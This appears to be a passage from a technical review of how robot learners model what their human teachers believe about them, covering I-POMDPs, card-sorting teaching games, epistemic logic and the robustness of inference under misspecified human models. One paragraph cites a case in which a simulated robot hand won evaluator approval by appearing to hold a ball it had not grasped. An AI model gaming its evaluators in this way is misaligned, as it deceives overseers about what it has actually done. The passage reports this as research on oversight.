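(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

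She plays another red diamond. The learner is still at 0.5, while her model of it goes up to 0.9:

(0.75 × 0.9) / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3) = 0.9

A third red diamond would take her to 0.96. Each one triples the odds in her model and teaches the learner nothing. A red oval in bin 1 would have settled the matter at once, because the diamond rule sends ovals to bin 2. (In the actual card game, one shape can go in either bin, so a single oval might not be enough.)

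In the I-POMDP, the mistake is in the observation function that the teacher attributes to the learner, which contains the likelihoods 0.9 and 0.3. Callaghan and colleagues looked for misunderstandings there, among other places, in 2025. Their 2026 version allows an error in any part of the model, although so far they have only altered how teachers observe. An owner would be wrong about her dog's reward function if she assumed that he takes biscuits as messages when he is trying to collect as many as he can.

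The example has taken the red rule as given, but the learner does not know that the rule is red. Nor does it know whether its teacher makes this mistake. It has to consider four interactive states, and after two red diamonds they look like this:

| Rule | How the teacher thinks the learner reads the cards | Her model of the learner's belief in red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | Correctly, as fitting both rules | 0.5 |
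| Red | As favoring the rule she is teaching | 0.9 |
| Diamonds | Correctly, as fitting both rules | 0.5 |
| Diamonds | As favoring the rule she is teaching | 0.1 |

This is why the interactive state has to keep the rule and the teacher together. If the four states are equally likely, the teacher's model of the learner's belief averages 0.5, which matches the learner's actual belief. A learner that stored only the average would conclude that her model was accurate. If it keeps the pairs, it can see that one kind of teacher thinks the learner is 90% sure of the right rule, whichever rule that is. It can then use the cards she plays next to judge which kind of teacher it has.

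### The price of nested beliefs

With two possible rules, a single number describes what the learner believes. The card game has 24 possible rules, so a belief is a list of 24 probabilities. Even if each probability had to be a multiple of 0.1, there would be about 93 million possible lists, and the teacher might think the learner held any one of them. Pairing each list with each rule gives 2.2 billion interactive states.

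Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz call this problem the curse of dimensionality. It also affects POMDPs, but is worse in I-POMDPs because the number of models grows exponentially with the number of levels. They distinguish it from the curse of history, which affects planning. To choose its best remark, the learner has to consider every card placement the teacher might make in response, every remark it could make after that, and so on. With ten possible remarks and 20 possible placements, one round can go 200 ways, two rounds 40,000 and three rounds eight million.

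A full solution to an I-POMDP gives the best action for every belief the agent could have. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi estimate that if an agent considers at most M models at each level, solving an I-POMDP with l levels is comparable to solving M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models and two levels, that would be about 100 POMDPs. Solving even one POMDP is PSPACE-hard for a plan of fixed length, which in practice means that nobody knows a method that is fast on all large cases. The problem is undecidable for a plan of unlimited length, so no program can solve every case.

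Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz found no straightforward way to use existing POMDP software by treating the teacher's beliefs as more facts about the world. The transition function would have to include how the teacher's beliefs change, and the learner would first have to solve its model of the teacher to work that out.

The interactive particle filter approximates the full set of interactive states with a sample of guesses, called particles. One particle might be that the rule is red and the teacher thinks the learner is 90% sure of it. For each particle, the algorithm predicts what the other agent will do, what it might observe and how its belief will change, using a smaller particle filter inside the model. It then weights each particle by how well it accounts for what the modeling agent observed, and draws a new sample in proportion to the weights, so better guesses become more common.

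This concentrates computation on the more probable beliefs, and in Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's experiments it needed less of it than dividing the space of beliefs into a regular grid. But each level of nesting still multiplies the work. With 100 particles at each level, two levels take 10,000 particles and three take a million. Their error bounds also apply only to a single level of nesting, but a second-order learner has two.

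The particle filter helps with the curse of dimensionality but not with planning. To plan, the agent in the same paper samples a few likely observations at each step and ignores the rest. In the card game, the learner would look ahead only to cards the teacher is likely to play. Another method, by Doshi and co-authors, groups models that probably lead to the same behavior and keeps a few representatives. A teacher who thinks the learner is at 0.88 will probably play the same card as one who thinks it is at 0.9, so the learner can keep just one of these two models.

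Callaghan and colleagues use the I-POMDP only to track beliefs. They never solve it for a plan, which is the step that takes the most computation. Tracking can take fairly little computation when the learner considers only a few kinds of teacher. Suppose there are five, each with a fixed way of interpreting what happens. Once the cards and remarks are known, each kind of teacher has one model of the learner for each rule. With 24 rules, there are 120 pairs of teacher and rule, and each pair needs a list of 24 probabilities, or 2,880 numbers in all.

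The learner scores only the remarks available to it now, so it cannot choose a remark that scores poorly now in order to lead the teacher to a better card three rounds later. This probably matters little in a game that four good cards can finish, but it could matter more in a long course of lessons. The learner also considers only a limited set of teacher types, so it can only recognize mistakes that somebody has written into one of them. Callaghan and colleagues say that the computational complexity has to come down before the approach can handle more complex tasks and richer models of people.

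### Reading the person's model from their movements

A robot learner can estimate what its teacher thinks from the lessons she has given. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) calls this an open-loop model. The robot assumes what the teacher believes at the start, then updates that estimate with everything she has seen. If it is wrong about her initial beliefs or about what she noticed, nothing she does will correct it. Brooks and Szafir instead tried to infer the person's model of the robot from her actions. In their example, a person near a robot arm that is packing a box walks close by if she is sure the arm will stay near the box, but keeps her distance if she thinks it might swing around.

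Brooks and Szafir tested this online with a game in which people moved a character across a grid to a goal and had to get past a virtual robot. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for the person's starting square or chased the person. Participants were told which behavior to expect, practiced once, and had to predict the robot's next move correctly before they could begin. The researchers therefore knew what each person thought about the robot, and could check whether their program inferred the same from the person's moves.

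The program assumes that people are noisily rational:

P(move | situation, model of the robot) ∝ e^(value of the move)

The value depends on what the person expects the robot to do. Brooks and Szafir set the cost of a move at 3, using data from ten of the 102 participants. At that setting, people choose an option about 20 times as often as one that is worse by the cost of one move. The program multiplies the probabilities of the choices along the whole path and picks the model of the robot that makes the path most likely.

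For the other 92 participants, the program picked correctly 45.2% of the time (25% by chance), and the right answer was among its top two 78.5% of the time (50% by chance). It mostly confused the stationary robot with the one that had a fixed goal, and the random robot with the chaser. Only the first two are safe to walk past, so people's paths may have mainly shown whether they felt safe. Inferring the person's model of the robot did not clearly help the program guess where the person was going, which was the second aim.

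People's actions carry information about how they see a robot, but a short walk carries only a little. The method would also need changing before a learner could use it. It assumes that the person's model stays the same, whereas a teacher's model of a learner should change with nearly every card. The models are also subintentional, meaning that they describe how the robot moves but not what it believes. Brooks and Szafir suggest combining the two approaches by predicting how the person's model changes and then correcting the prediction from what the person does. The equation in the card game has this form, using P to predict the teacher's new belief and Ω to check the prediction.

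### Logic in place of probabilities

In *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Dissing and Bolander (2020) represent nested beliefs without probabilities. Their humanoid robot, Pepper, keeps a set of possible worlds. For each person, it also keeps links from each world to the worlds that person would consider possible if that world were the real one. A person believes a statement if it is true in every world their links lead to. To find what one person thinks another believes, the robot follows the first person's links and then the second's, and it can continue like this to any depth.

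When somebody acts, the robot makes two copies of the worlds and changes only one to include the action. Links for people who saw the action stay within the changed copy, and links for everyone else lead back to the unchanged one. In the standard test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. Anne's links now lead to a world where the marble is in the box, and Sally's lead to one where it is in the basket.

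Fifty people acted out stories of this kind with colored cubes in 25 trials. The robot correctly identified the false beliefs in every trial, although in most of them someone had to repeat an action the cameras had missed. Dissing and Bolander also devised a second-order test with three people. A leaves the room, B moves a cube from box 1 to box 2 and leaves, and C puts it back in box 1. Then A returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves again. A and B are both right that the cube is in box 2, but each wrongly believes the other thinks it is in box 1. The robot tracked these beliefs with four worlds, and nobody had programmed it for this story.

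The logic works well for recording who was present for which lesson, and it takes little computation even at nesting depths that an I-POMDP could not handle. It is less suited to the card game, where the teacher often misjudges how confident the learner is. It can represent a teacher who thinks the learner has ruled out diamonds, but not one who thinks the learner's confidence is 0.75 and will soon think it is 0.9.

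Dissing and Bolander also assume that the robot knows everything, which a learner by definition does not. Their robot can tell people that a cube has moved, but this version of the logic cannot model someone recovering from a false belief. To correct its teacher, a learner needs to predict that recovery. They suggest dealing with both problems by using a richer logic that ranks possible worlds by plausibility.

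### Six minds

*Communicative Learning* (Yuan and Zhu, 2023) proposes a framework for teaching and learning in general, with six "minds". Two are what the teacher knows and what the student knows. Two more are the teacher's estimate of the student's mind and the student's estimate of the teacher's. The fifth, the common mind, holds what both know, both know that the other knows, and so on without end. The sixth, called God's mind, holds the facts.

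A small guessing game shows what a teacher and student can achieve by reasoning about each other. Set A contains the numbers 1, 2 and 3, set B contains 4, 5 and 6, set C contains only 4 and 5, and set D contains 1, 2, 4 and 6. The teacher has one set in mind and names a number from it. Only set A contains 3, so a helpful teacher would use 3 for that set. A 1 or a 2 must then mean set D. That leaves 6 for set B, and 4 or 5 for set C. One number is enough to identify any of the sets if the student reasons this way and the teacher knows it.

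The same strategy causes a misunderstanding if the teacher is wrong about the student. Suppose she says 5, meaning set C, to a student who takes numbers literally. Two sets contain a 5, so the student gives each a probability of 0.5. The teacher thinks the student is certain of set C and stops.

None of the six minds lets the student represent this mistake. Yuan and Zhu model only one level of recursion, to keep the computation manageable, so the student estimates what the teacher knows but not what she thinks the student knows. The common mind partly makes up for this. The table-setting robot could note that the mug's position is not yet common knowledge between it and Monday's teacher, which would be reason enough to mention it. But the robot can't infer from a missing entry in the common mind whether she thinks it is unsure about the mug, thinks it has learned the wrong place, or has no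 opinion about what it knows. It would need a second-order model to distinguish these cases.

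## How a learner infers that its teacher is mistaken about it

The learner in the two-rule game still has four possible interactive states to consider, each pairing a rule with a kind of teacher. The cards are evidence about both. A teacher who thinks the learner is nearly sure of the rule will play different cards from one who knows the learner is undecided. The learner therefore predicts what the teacher would play in each state, compares the predictions with the card it receives, and shifts probability toward the states that fit that card best.

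Callaghan and colleagues have proposed two sets of candidates, one in 2025 and another in 2026.

### Teachers who take more or less notice

The candidates in Callaghan and colleagues' 2025 proposal differ in how rationally they interpret the robot's remarks. Each has its own observation function and temperature, β.

Suppose the robot says "I'm unsure if reds belong in Pile 1." The remark scores 1 under the explanation that the robot is unsure and 0 under the explanation that it is sure. If a noisily rational teacher weighs each explanation by e^(score/β), then with a β of 0.5 she considers the remark about seven times as likely to come from an unsure robot as from a sure one. With a β of 10, the ratio is only 1.1, so she learns almost nothing from the remark.

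The robot cannot see the teacher's β, so it estimates it from the next card she plays. If the card helps to settle what belongs in Pile 1, her β is probably low. If she carries on as though the robot had said nothing, her β is probably high. The robot makes this estimate while it learns the rule, using the same cards for both.

The candidates can also differ in how rational the teacher thinks the robot is, which could explain why a teacher might work through the deck in order. Callaghan and colleagues planned to test the method on simulated teachers whose observation functions they had set, so they could check the robot's estimate against the truth.

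A temperature can describe a teacher who pays little attention, but it poorly describes one who is consistently wrong in a particular direction. The teacher in the two-rule game made the second kind of error. She overestimated what the learner had gathered from every red diamond, always in favor of the rule she had in mind.

### Two biases

In their 2026 version, Callaghan and colleagues model errors of this kind with a function C, which systematically changes one part of the teacher's model. They use C to represent two biases from psychology.

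The representativeness heuristic is the habit of judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Someone who hears that a man is shy and tidy may guess that he is a librarian, forgetting how many more farmers there are. Callaghan and colleagues use a version from economics called local thinking, in which a person attends to only a few features when making the comparison. The fewer the features, the stronger the heuristic. They write it as a change to the observation function:

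Ω_C(is, o) = P(o | is, cos(Φ(is), Φ(o)); β)

The interactive state, *is*, includes the rule, and *o* is the observation, such as a card. Φ turns each of them into a weighted list of features. The cosine measures how similar the two lists are, from 0 if they have nothing in common to 1 if they match. β now controls how much the similarity affects the likelihood, and it also distinguishes one candidate teacher from another.

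In the two-bin game, each rule can be described by the two values it names and each card by its four values. The cosine similarity between a rule and a card is the number of values they share, divided by the square root of 2 × 4. A red card shares one value with the rule "red in bin 1, blue in bin 2", so it scores 1/√8, or 0.35. A blue card scores the same, and a green card scores 0. If the teacher attends only to color, each card is reduced to one value, so the score for red and blue cards doubles to 0.71 and the score for green cards stays at 0.

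A teacher who thinks this way keeps sorting red and blue cards because they resemble the rule. She neglects green cards, which don't, although the learner needs to see a green card in each bin. She also forgets to rule out other classes, for example by varying the shapes.

The same function can produce the teacher's mistake in the two-rule game. The red rule names only one value in that game, so for a teacher who attends only to color, a red diamond has a similarity of 1 to the red rule and 0 to the diamond rule. One simple way to complete the formula is to multiply each likelihood by e^(β × similarity). A β of 1.1 then makes the card look three times as likely under the red rule as under the diamond rule, which matches the ratio of 0.9 to 0.3 that misled her.

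Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for what fits one's existing beliefs or expectations. Callaghan and colleagues model it with the same function as the representativeness heuristic, but apply the function to the learner's remarks. The bias therefore affects what the teacher infers from the learner's replies, rather than what she thinks the learner infers from her cards. A teacher with red and blue in mind expects to hear about red and blue. If the learner says it is unsure whether bin 1 is for diamonds, she gives the remark little weight because it doesn't resemble anything she expected, and she plays another red card.

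Both biases therefore lead to too many red and blue cards, so a learner would struggle to tell the biases apart from the cards alone. The difference should show after the learner says something unexpected, because a teacher with only the representativeness heuristic has misjudged her cards but can still take in the remark.

### Judging a teacher by her cards

Suppose that a biased teacher in the two-rule game plays a red diamond with a probability of 0.8, and an unbiased one with a probability of 0.2, because she usually prefers a card that separates the two rules. The learner starts with a belief of 0.5 that its teacher is biased. After two red diamonds, that belief is:

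(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94

The first card takes it to 0.8, and a third would take it to 0.98. If the bias works in the same way under either rule, the four interactive states now look like this:

| Rule | Teacher | Her model of the learner's belief in red | Probability at the start | Probability after two red diamonds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | Unbiased | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
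| Red | Biased | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Diamonds | Unbiased | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Diamonds | Biased | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

The learner knows no more about the rule than it did at the start, since red and diamonds still have a probability of 0.5 each. But it is now fairly confident that the teacher mistakenly thinks the learner is 90% sure of whichever rule she is teaching.

Callaghan and colleagues use a cruder test instead of these graded likelihoods. The learner expects a particular card from each candidate teacher, scores the candidate 1 if that card is played and 0 if it isn't, and gives more probability to the candidates that match. If it used these scores as likelihoods, a single red diamond would make it certain that its teacher was biased, and a later card that only an unbiased teacher would play would then eliminate the last candidate. The beliefs they report stop short of certainty,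 so the learner presumably applies the test less strictly. The test still discards information, because an unbiased teacher may have several equally good cards to choose from, and all but the expected one score the same as a bad card.

### Simulated sessions

Callaghan and colleagues checked the method by simulating teachers, some with the biases and some without, teaching the rule "diamonds in bin 1, ovals in bin 2" to a ToM-0 learner and a ToM-2 learner. With an unbiased teacher, both learners were still in session at round 7 but finished before round 23. With a biased teacher, both were still in session at round 31. Callaghan and colleagues attributed the longer sessions to the representativeness heuristic.

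The ToM-2 learner ended with a belief of 0.9 in the correct teacher model when the teacher was unbiased and 0.99 when she was biased. The belief may be higher for the biased teacher only because her session was longer and gave the learner more cards as evidence.

One of the learner's remarks suggests that it can infer a bias in an unbiased teacher. At round 5, it told such a teacher that she seemed to want it to know that bin 1 was for squiggles, although diamonds were still possible. The learner is supposed to make remarks of this form only when it detects a mistaken belief. It was also wrong about what she wanted to teach, because the rule put diamonds in bin 1. The learner had settled on the right teacher model by the end, but a human teacher would already have heard the mistaken remark.

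Callaghan and colleagues present the sessions as a qualitative check and do not report how often the learner picks the wrong teacher. The check also favors the learner, because the simulated teacher is always one of the learner's candidates, while a human teacher might not be.

### Other reasons for a redundant card

People have good reasons to play a card that teaches nothing. A cautious teacher may repeat a card in case the learner missed it, and another may want to check that the learner gives the same answer twice. Others follow a routine. Mark Ho and co-authors studied people guiding a learner with limited knowledge through a network of paths to the most rewarding route. These teachers combined general rules of thumb with reasoning about what the learner knew, and the most effective ones did more of this reasoning.

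The two-rule game could also include a teacher who knows exactly how the learner reads cards but plays red diamonds out of habit, again with probability 0.8. If the three kinds of teacher start out equally likely, then after two red diamonds the biased and habitual teachers each have a probability of 0.48, and the unbiased one has 0.03. More red diamonds will never distinguish the biased teacher from the habitual one. A learner that didn't consider the habitual teacher would be 94% sure that its teacher had misjudged it, when it should be only 48% sure.

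Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that in some cases no amount of watching can reveal a bias. They consider a user who repeatedly chooses among slot machines and an observer who sees the choices but not the payouts. Suppose the user mistakes a quarter of losses for wins. Machines that pay out 40% of the time then appear to the user to pay out 55% (0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6). This user chooses exactly as an unbiased user would if the machines really did pay out 55% of the time, so the observer cannot tell from the choices which user it is watching.

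That proof covers a fixed bias, one that distorts every loss equally. Confirmation bias gets stronger as the user becomes more confident, and Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect it by forcing a run of losses on one machine. An unbiased user gives up on the machine, while a user who was already confident in it explains the losses away and keeps playing. The observer can calculate in advance how many losses are needed. Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching is an open question.

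A card-game learner has more evidence than this observer, because it knows every remark its teacher has heard. It can also intervene without deceiving her, by saying something true that she doesn't expect. For example, it could say it is unsure whether bin 1 is for reds or diamonds. If she switches to a red oval, she had probably misjudged the learner. If she plays another red diamond, she may be following a habit, or confirmation bias may have led her to disregard the remark.

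### Assuming that the teacher is helpful

The learner in Shafto and colleagues' model and the student in Yuan and Zhu's guessing game both learn more from an example by assuming that the teacher chose it to be helpful.

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, extend this reasoning to learners that adjust numerical parameters, such as those of an image classifier. In each round, the teacher sees a batch of 20 examples and the learner's current response to each, and picks the example that should bring the learner closest to the right parameters. The learner models her choice as noisily rational:

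P(example | target) ∝ e^(β × how much the example would help a learner reach that target)

An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters to reduce its error on the chosen example. A teacher-aware learner does this too, then makes a second adjustment by comparing the chosen example with those in the batch, weighting each by how likely the teacher was to pick it. In effect, the second adjustment moves the learner toward a target that would have made this example the best choice. When β is 0, the learner treats the teacher's choice as random, and the second adjustment disappears.

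Yuan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a teacher-aware learner makes at least as much progress as an ordinary one. In their simulations, it learned considerably faster even when it saw only one of the examples the teacher had not chosen. Their teacher is also mistaken about the learner, because she assumes it is an ordinary one that makes only the first adjustment. The researchers built this mistake in, so the learner doesn't have to infer it.

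*Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* also tested the method on 20 university students, who taught learners which squares on a map were good and which were bad. In each round, a student looked at the learner's current estimate of the map and chose the most helpful of ten arrows. The teacher-aware learner did better than the ordinary one on all five maps (p < 0.01). When a program replaced the students and picked arrows at random, the advantage disappeared and the results varied much more. The paper's appendix attributes this to over-interpretation, because the learner was finding reasons for random choices.

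The learner needs an accurate model of how the teacher chooses examples. In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues used a teacher who always picked the least helpful example. Ordinary learners barely improved, but a learner that knew her strategy learned effectively by reversing the sign of β.

A learner that doesn't know whether its teacher is choosing helpfully has to decide which assumption is safer. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare a pedagogic person, who acts in order to teach, with a literal one, who simply does the task. The guessing game illustrates their result if a literal teacher names any number in her set at random. The table shows how often the student's best guess is right when the four sets are equally likely:

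| | Student assumes a helpful teacher | Student assumes a literal teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher is helpful | 100% | 75% |
| Teacher is literal | 54% | 58% |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four combinations come in this order, apart from possible ties, in every game where person and robot share the same goal. The proof has three steps:

- With a helpful teacher, a student who expects help does at least as well as one who does not, because expecting help is the best response to her.
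- With a student who takes her literally, a helpful teacher does at least as well as a literal one, because she chooses her examples to suit that student.
- With a literal teacher, a student who takes her literally does at least as well as one who expects help, because taking her literally is the best response.

It follows that a student who wrongly expects help (54%) never does better than one who wrongly expects none (75%). Milli and Dragan conclude that assuming a literal teacher is safer, and its worst result is better, at 58% compared with 54% for assuming a helpful one. But the proof only ranks the results and doesn't measure the gaps between them. In this game, wrongly assuming a literal teacher lowers the student's score by 25 percentage points, while wrongly assuming a helpful one lowers it by about four. The student should therefore assume a helpful teacher if more than one teacher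 in seven is helpful.

Data from people give a stronger reason for caution. Milli and Dragan reanalyzed an experiment in which 60 people moved across grids of colored tiles, some of which reduced their score. Some participants were told that a learner would study their route, and the others just played for points. Robots then had to infer from each route which colors were dangerous. The robot that expected teaching did worse than the literal robot with people who were just playing. It also did slightly worse with people trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant.

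Part of the reason is that not everyone told to teach does so. The teaching model fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. This explains only part of the gap, so people must also have departed from the model in ways they did not identify.

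The students in Yuan and colleagues' experiment could see the learner's current estimate and had only ten options, all of which the learner knew. Either condition could explain why assuming a helpful teacher worked there. The card game is similar in that its set of cards is fixed, but the teacher has to work out what the learner knows from the learner's remarks.

### A better prediction can give a worse inference

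Callaghan and colleagues' learner judges candidate models of its teacher by how well they predict her cards. However, Milli and Dragan prove that a model of people can become better at predicting what they do but less useful for inferring why they do it.

The proof uses a small example, restated here with cards. Nine teachers each play one card. Three know what the learner has learned, and of these, two play a new card and one plays a borderline card. The other six think the learner has fallen behind, and of these, four repeat an old card and two play a borderline card. One model of teachers has all these proportions right. Another has them right for the first three teachers but reverses them for the other six, predicting that they play borderline cards two-thirds of the time.

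The nine cards are four times as likely under the accurate model as under the inaccurate one. But suppose the learner wrongly assumes that the two kinds of teacher are equally common. A new or repeated card identifies the teacher under either model. After a borderline card, a learner using the accurate model gives even odds that the teacher thinks the learner has fallen behind, while one using the inaccurate model gives odds of two to one. Two to one is correct, since two of the three borderline cards came from such teachers. The inaccurate model does better because its error happens to cancel out the learner's wrong assumption.

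So a learner could correctly predict more of its teacher's cards and still have a less accurate estimate of what she thinks it knows. To check that estimate, researchers would have to ask human teachers what they think the learner knows and compare their answers with it.

### Teachers who match no candidate

A learner that compares candidates only with each other can become confident in a bad one. Suppose the teacher plays the deck in order, and the learner's two candidates give each of her cards a probability of 0.02 and 0.01. Both predict poorly, but after five cards the learner gives the first a 97% probability of being right. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes methods that guard against this: the robot checks how well its hypotheses explain what a person did and flags whatever they cannot explain. A card-game learner could do the same by watching for a run of cards to which every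 candidate gave a low probability. It could then tell that it did not understand its teacher, but not what she believed.

A teacher may also misjudge what a robot has learned for reasons other than the representativeness heuristic or confirmation bias. Dallas and colleagues found that teachers judge learning by what a robot visibly does, so a teacher might think a robot has learned nothing because it sat still. If the robot considers only teachers with either bias, it will attribute her mistake to one of the two.

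A teacher's beliefs can also change during a lesson. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier methods that infer what people want while allowing for their errors assume that people behave in the same way throughout. Similarly, a learner that assigns its teacher a fixed bias will be slow to notice if she realizes her mistake halfway through the lesson, which is what the robot's remarks are meant to make her do. If each card has a likelihood of 0.8 under one hypothesis and 0.2 under the other, then after ten cards typical of a biased teacher, the learner must see ten typical of an unbiased one to return to its starting belief.

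The harm a wrong model does depends on the error. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares robots that know what kind of irrationality a person has with robots that always assume noisy rationality. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality hurt the robots' inferences about what people wanted far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a shortsighted person may head for a small reward nearby because she cannot see a larger one further off. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more to her.

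Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that one can construct a small error in a model of human behavior that causes an arbitrarily large error about what the person wants. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error about what the person wants grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so improving the model helps. A bound on errors about what a teacher thinks the learner knows would need its own proof, because their result covers only errors about what people want.

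Another approach is to use a model broad enough to include the true one. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study people who evaluate an AI system while misunderstanding what it did. In one example they cite, a simulated robot hand earned approval for holding a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the system correctly modeled the evaluators' belief that it had grasped the ball, it could learn that they wanted the ball grasped. Since nobody can specify people's beliefs exactly, Lang and Forré say that a model "covers" the true one if it can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. They prove that a covering model can replace the true one if it also leaves no ambiguity about the person's values.

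This theoretical result does not directly apply to a learner that must also work out which beliefs its teacher holds. A broader list of candidate beliefs is more likely to include the teacher's, but the learner needs more cards to tell the candidates apart, and a good teacher can finish the card game with four.

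## How a learner chooses what to tell its teacher

After two red diamonds, the learner in the two-rule game is still undecided between reds and diamonds, and it is 94% sure that its teacher has misjudged it. It has to tell her so to get a more useful card. A ToM-0 learner could describe only its own belief, while a second-order learner can also say what the teacher seems to think. This makes its reply longer, and what it says about her belief may be wrong.

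Callaghan and colleagues assume that people expect two kinds of feedback from a learner, one that seeks information and one that reveals it. Their 2026 learner seeks information by default, using what they call a confidence statement. When it detects a mistaken belief, it also makes an understanding statement, which shows the teacher what it knows about the feature she seems to be teaching.

### Naming a feature and how sure the learner is of it

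A confidence statement is one of three phrases ("I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if") followed by a claim about one feature of the rule. The claim can be about the class, such as "the class is color", or a bin, such as "bin 1 is for reds".

The learner looks for a claim that would give it a lot of information if the teacher settled it. In the two-bin game, 16 rules remain after the first card, four from each class. Suppose that card was red and went into bin 1. If the teacher then showed whether the class was color, the learner would gain 0.81 bits on average. If she showed whether bin 1 was for reds, it would gain only 0.54, because just two of the 16 rules name red for bin 1. So the learner should start with the class. In all four simulated sessions that Callaghan and colleagues describe, its first remark was "I'm unsure if the Class is Color." (Any of the other three classes would have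 done as well.)

The learner is more likely to say "I'm unsure if" when its probability is spread more evenly over the possible features, and more likely to say "I know" as the probability concentrates on one. After one card, each class has a probability of one quarter, the most even spread possible.

In 2025, Callaghan and colleagues proposed a slightly different rule, in which the learner chooses a phrase that matches its confidence in the feature it is naming. If the learner is 90% sure that bin 1 is for reds but mentions diamonds, the 2026 rule favors "I know" because the learner's belief is concentrated, yet "I know bin 1 is for diamonds" would be false. The 2026 rule therefore works only if the learner reserves confident phrases for the feature it favors.

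Another drawback of choosing claims strictly by information gain is that the learner won't say "I know" about anything until it has nothing left to ask, because it gains nothing when the teacher settles something it already knows. In the 2025 proposal, the robot tells a teacher who wants to show it every red card, "I know Reds belong in Pile 1." A robot that chose strictly by information gain, and was sure about reds but unsure about greens, would talk about greens instead, and the teacher might keep showing it red cards.

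### Telling the teacher what she seems to think

In Callaghan and colleagues' example, the understanding statement is "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape", and the confidence statement that completes the sentence is "but it's still possible that the Class is Fill." The first shows the teacher that the learner has noticed what she is trying to convey, and the second shows her what her cards have not yet ruled out.

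They describe the understanding statement as a "nudge" for teachers with confirmation bias. The statement begins with the rule the teacher expects to hear about, which presumably makes her more likely to take in the rest.

To decide which feature to mention, the learner gives each one a score. It starts with the gap between its own belief in the feature and the belief that the teacher attributes to it:

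gap = | own belief − attributed belief |

It then weights the gap:

score = own belief × Σ (probability of the teacher model × Σ attributed belief × gap)

The outer sum runs over the candidate models of the teacher. For each model, the inner sum runs over the beliefs that a teacher fitting it thinks the learner might hold, since she may be unsure what the learner believes. In the two-rule game, each modeled teacher attributes just one belief to the learner, so the inner sum has a single term.

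Take the feature "bin 1 is for reds" after two red diamonds. The learner's own belief is 0.5. If the teacher is teaching red and is biased, which has a weight of 0.94, she thinks the learner's belief is 0.9, so the gap is 0.4. If she is unbiased, she correctly thinks it is 0.5, and there is no gap. The score is:

0.5 × 0.94 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.17

This score includes only the teachers who would be teaching red. Callaghan and colleagues' compact formula also allows the learner to include teachers who would be teaching diamonds in the average, which would lower the score to about 0.09.

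If 0.17 is high enough, the learner says something like "It seems like you want me to know bin 1 is for reds, but it could still be for diamonds." A teacher who believes this will see why a third red diamond would be pointless and will play a red oval instead.

However, the score for "bin 1 is for diamonds" is also 0.17, because the learner has no evidence about which of the two rules the teacher is teaching. It could just as well say that she seems to want it to know about diamonds. She would still learn that it was undecided, but she might also wonder how it got the idea about diamonds. The simulated learner guessed wrong in the full game too, when it made a mistaken remark about squiggles.

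### Which mistakes score highest

With a single teacher model, the score is simply own belief × attributed belief × gap. Here are some values:

| Learner's own belief | Belief the teacher attributes to it | Gap | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The highest possible score, 0.25, occurs when one of the two beliefs is certain and the other is 50/50. Surprisingly, the score is zero in the last row, where the learner is certain of something and the teacher thinks the learner has ruled it out, even though this is the largest possible gap. The score in the row above is only slightly higher, because a teacher who thinks the learner has barely begun gets the same score as one who is almost right.

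Callaghan and colleagues do not discuss this case. They may have had little reason to, because a teacher who plays correct cards and expects the learner to understand them is unlikely to conclude that the learner has ruled out the right answer. Both factors are also useful. Multiplying by the learner's own belief keeps it from commenting on features it thinks the rule doesn't involve. Multiplying by the attributed belief directs its comments toward what the teacher thinks she has taught, which is where a teacher who uses the representativeness heuristic makes mistakes.

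The near-zero case is more realistic. Suppose the learner knows the whole rule, but the teacher thinks the learner still considers all 24 rules equally likely. Two of those rules name red for bin 1, so she thinks the learner sees a 1/12 chance that bin 1 is for reds. The score is 0.08, less than half the score in the two-rule game, where the teacher's mistake was smaller. A broader feature scores higher, at 0.19, because she thinks the learner sees a 1/4 chance that the class is color.

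But the wording is a problem even if the score is high enough. In all five understanding statements that Callaghan and colleagues print from the simulated sessions, the learner tells the teacher that something else is still possible. This suits a teacher who overestimates the learner. If the teacher underestimates the learner, the statement needs an ending such as "and I already know that", which none of the printed examples has.

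Mirenzi and Admoni's score, by contrast, is highest where the teacher most underestimates what the learner knows. Their learner makes statements by showing pairs of table arrangements. Among the statements that remove no probability from its own belief, it chooses the one that removes the most from the teacher's model of that belief. If the learner is certain where the mug goes and the teacher's model gives that place a probability of 0.1, showing her the place removes 0.9 of the probability in her model.

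Mirenzi and Admoni's score doesn't work when the teacher overestimates what the learner knows. If the learner is undecided between two places and the teacher thinks it is certain of one, any statement it may make must leave both places open. The teacher's model of the learner contains only one of them, so the statement rules nothing out and scores zero. They designed their method for teachers who have missed a lesson, and they say it needs extending to cover biased ones. A household robot would meet both kinds of mistake, so it would need something from each method.

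### The price of an extra sentence

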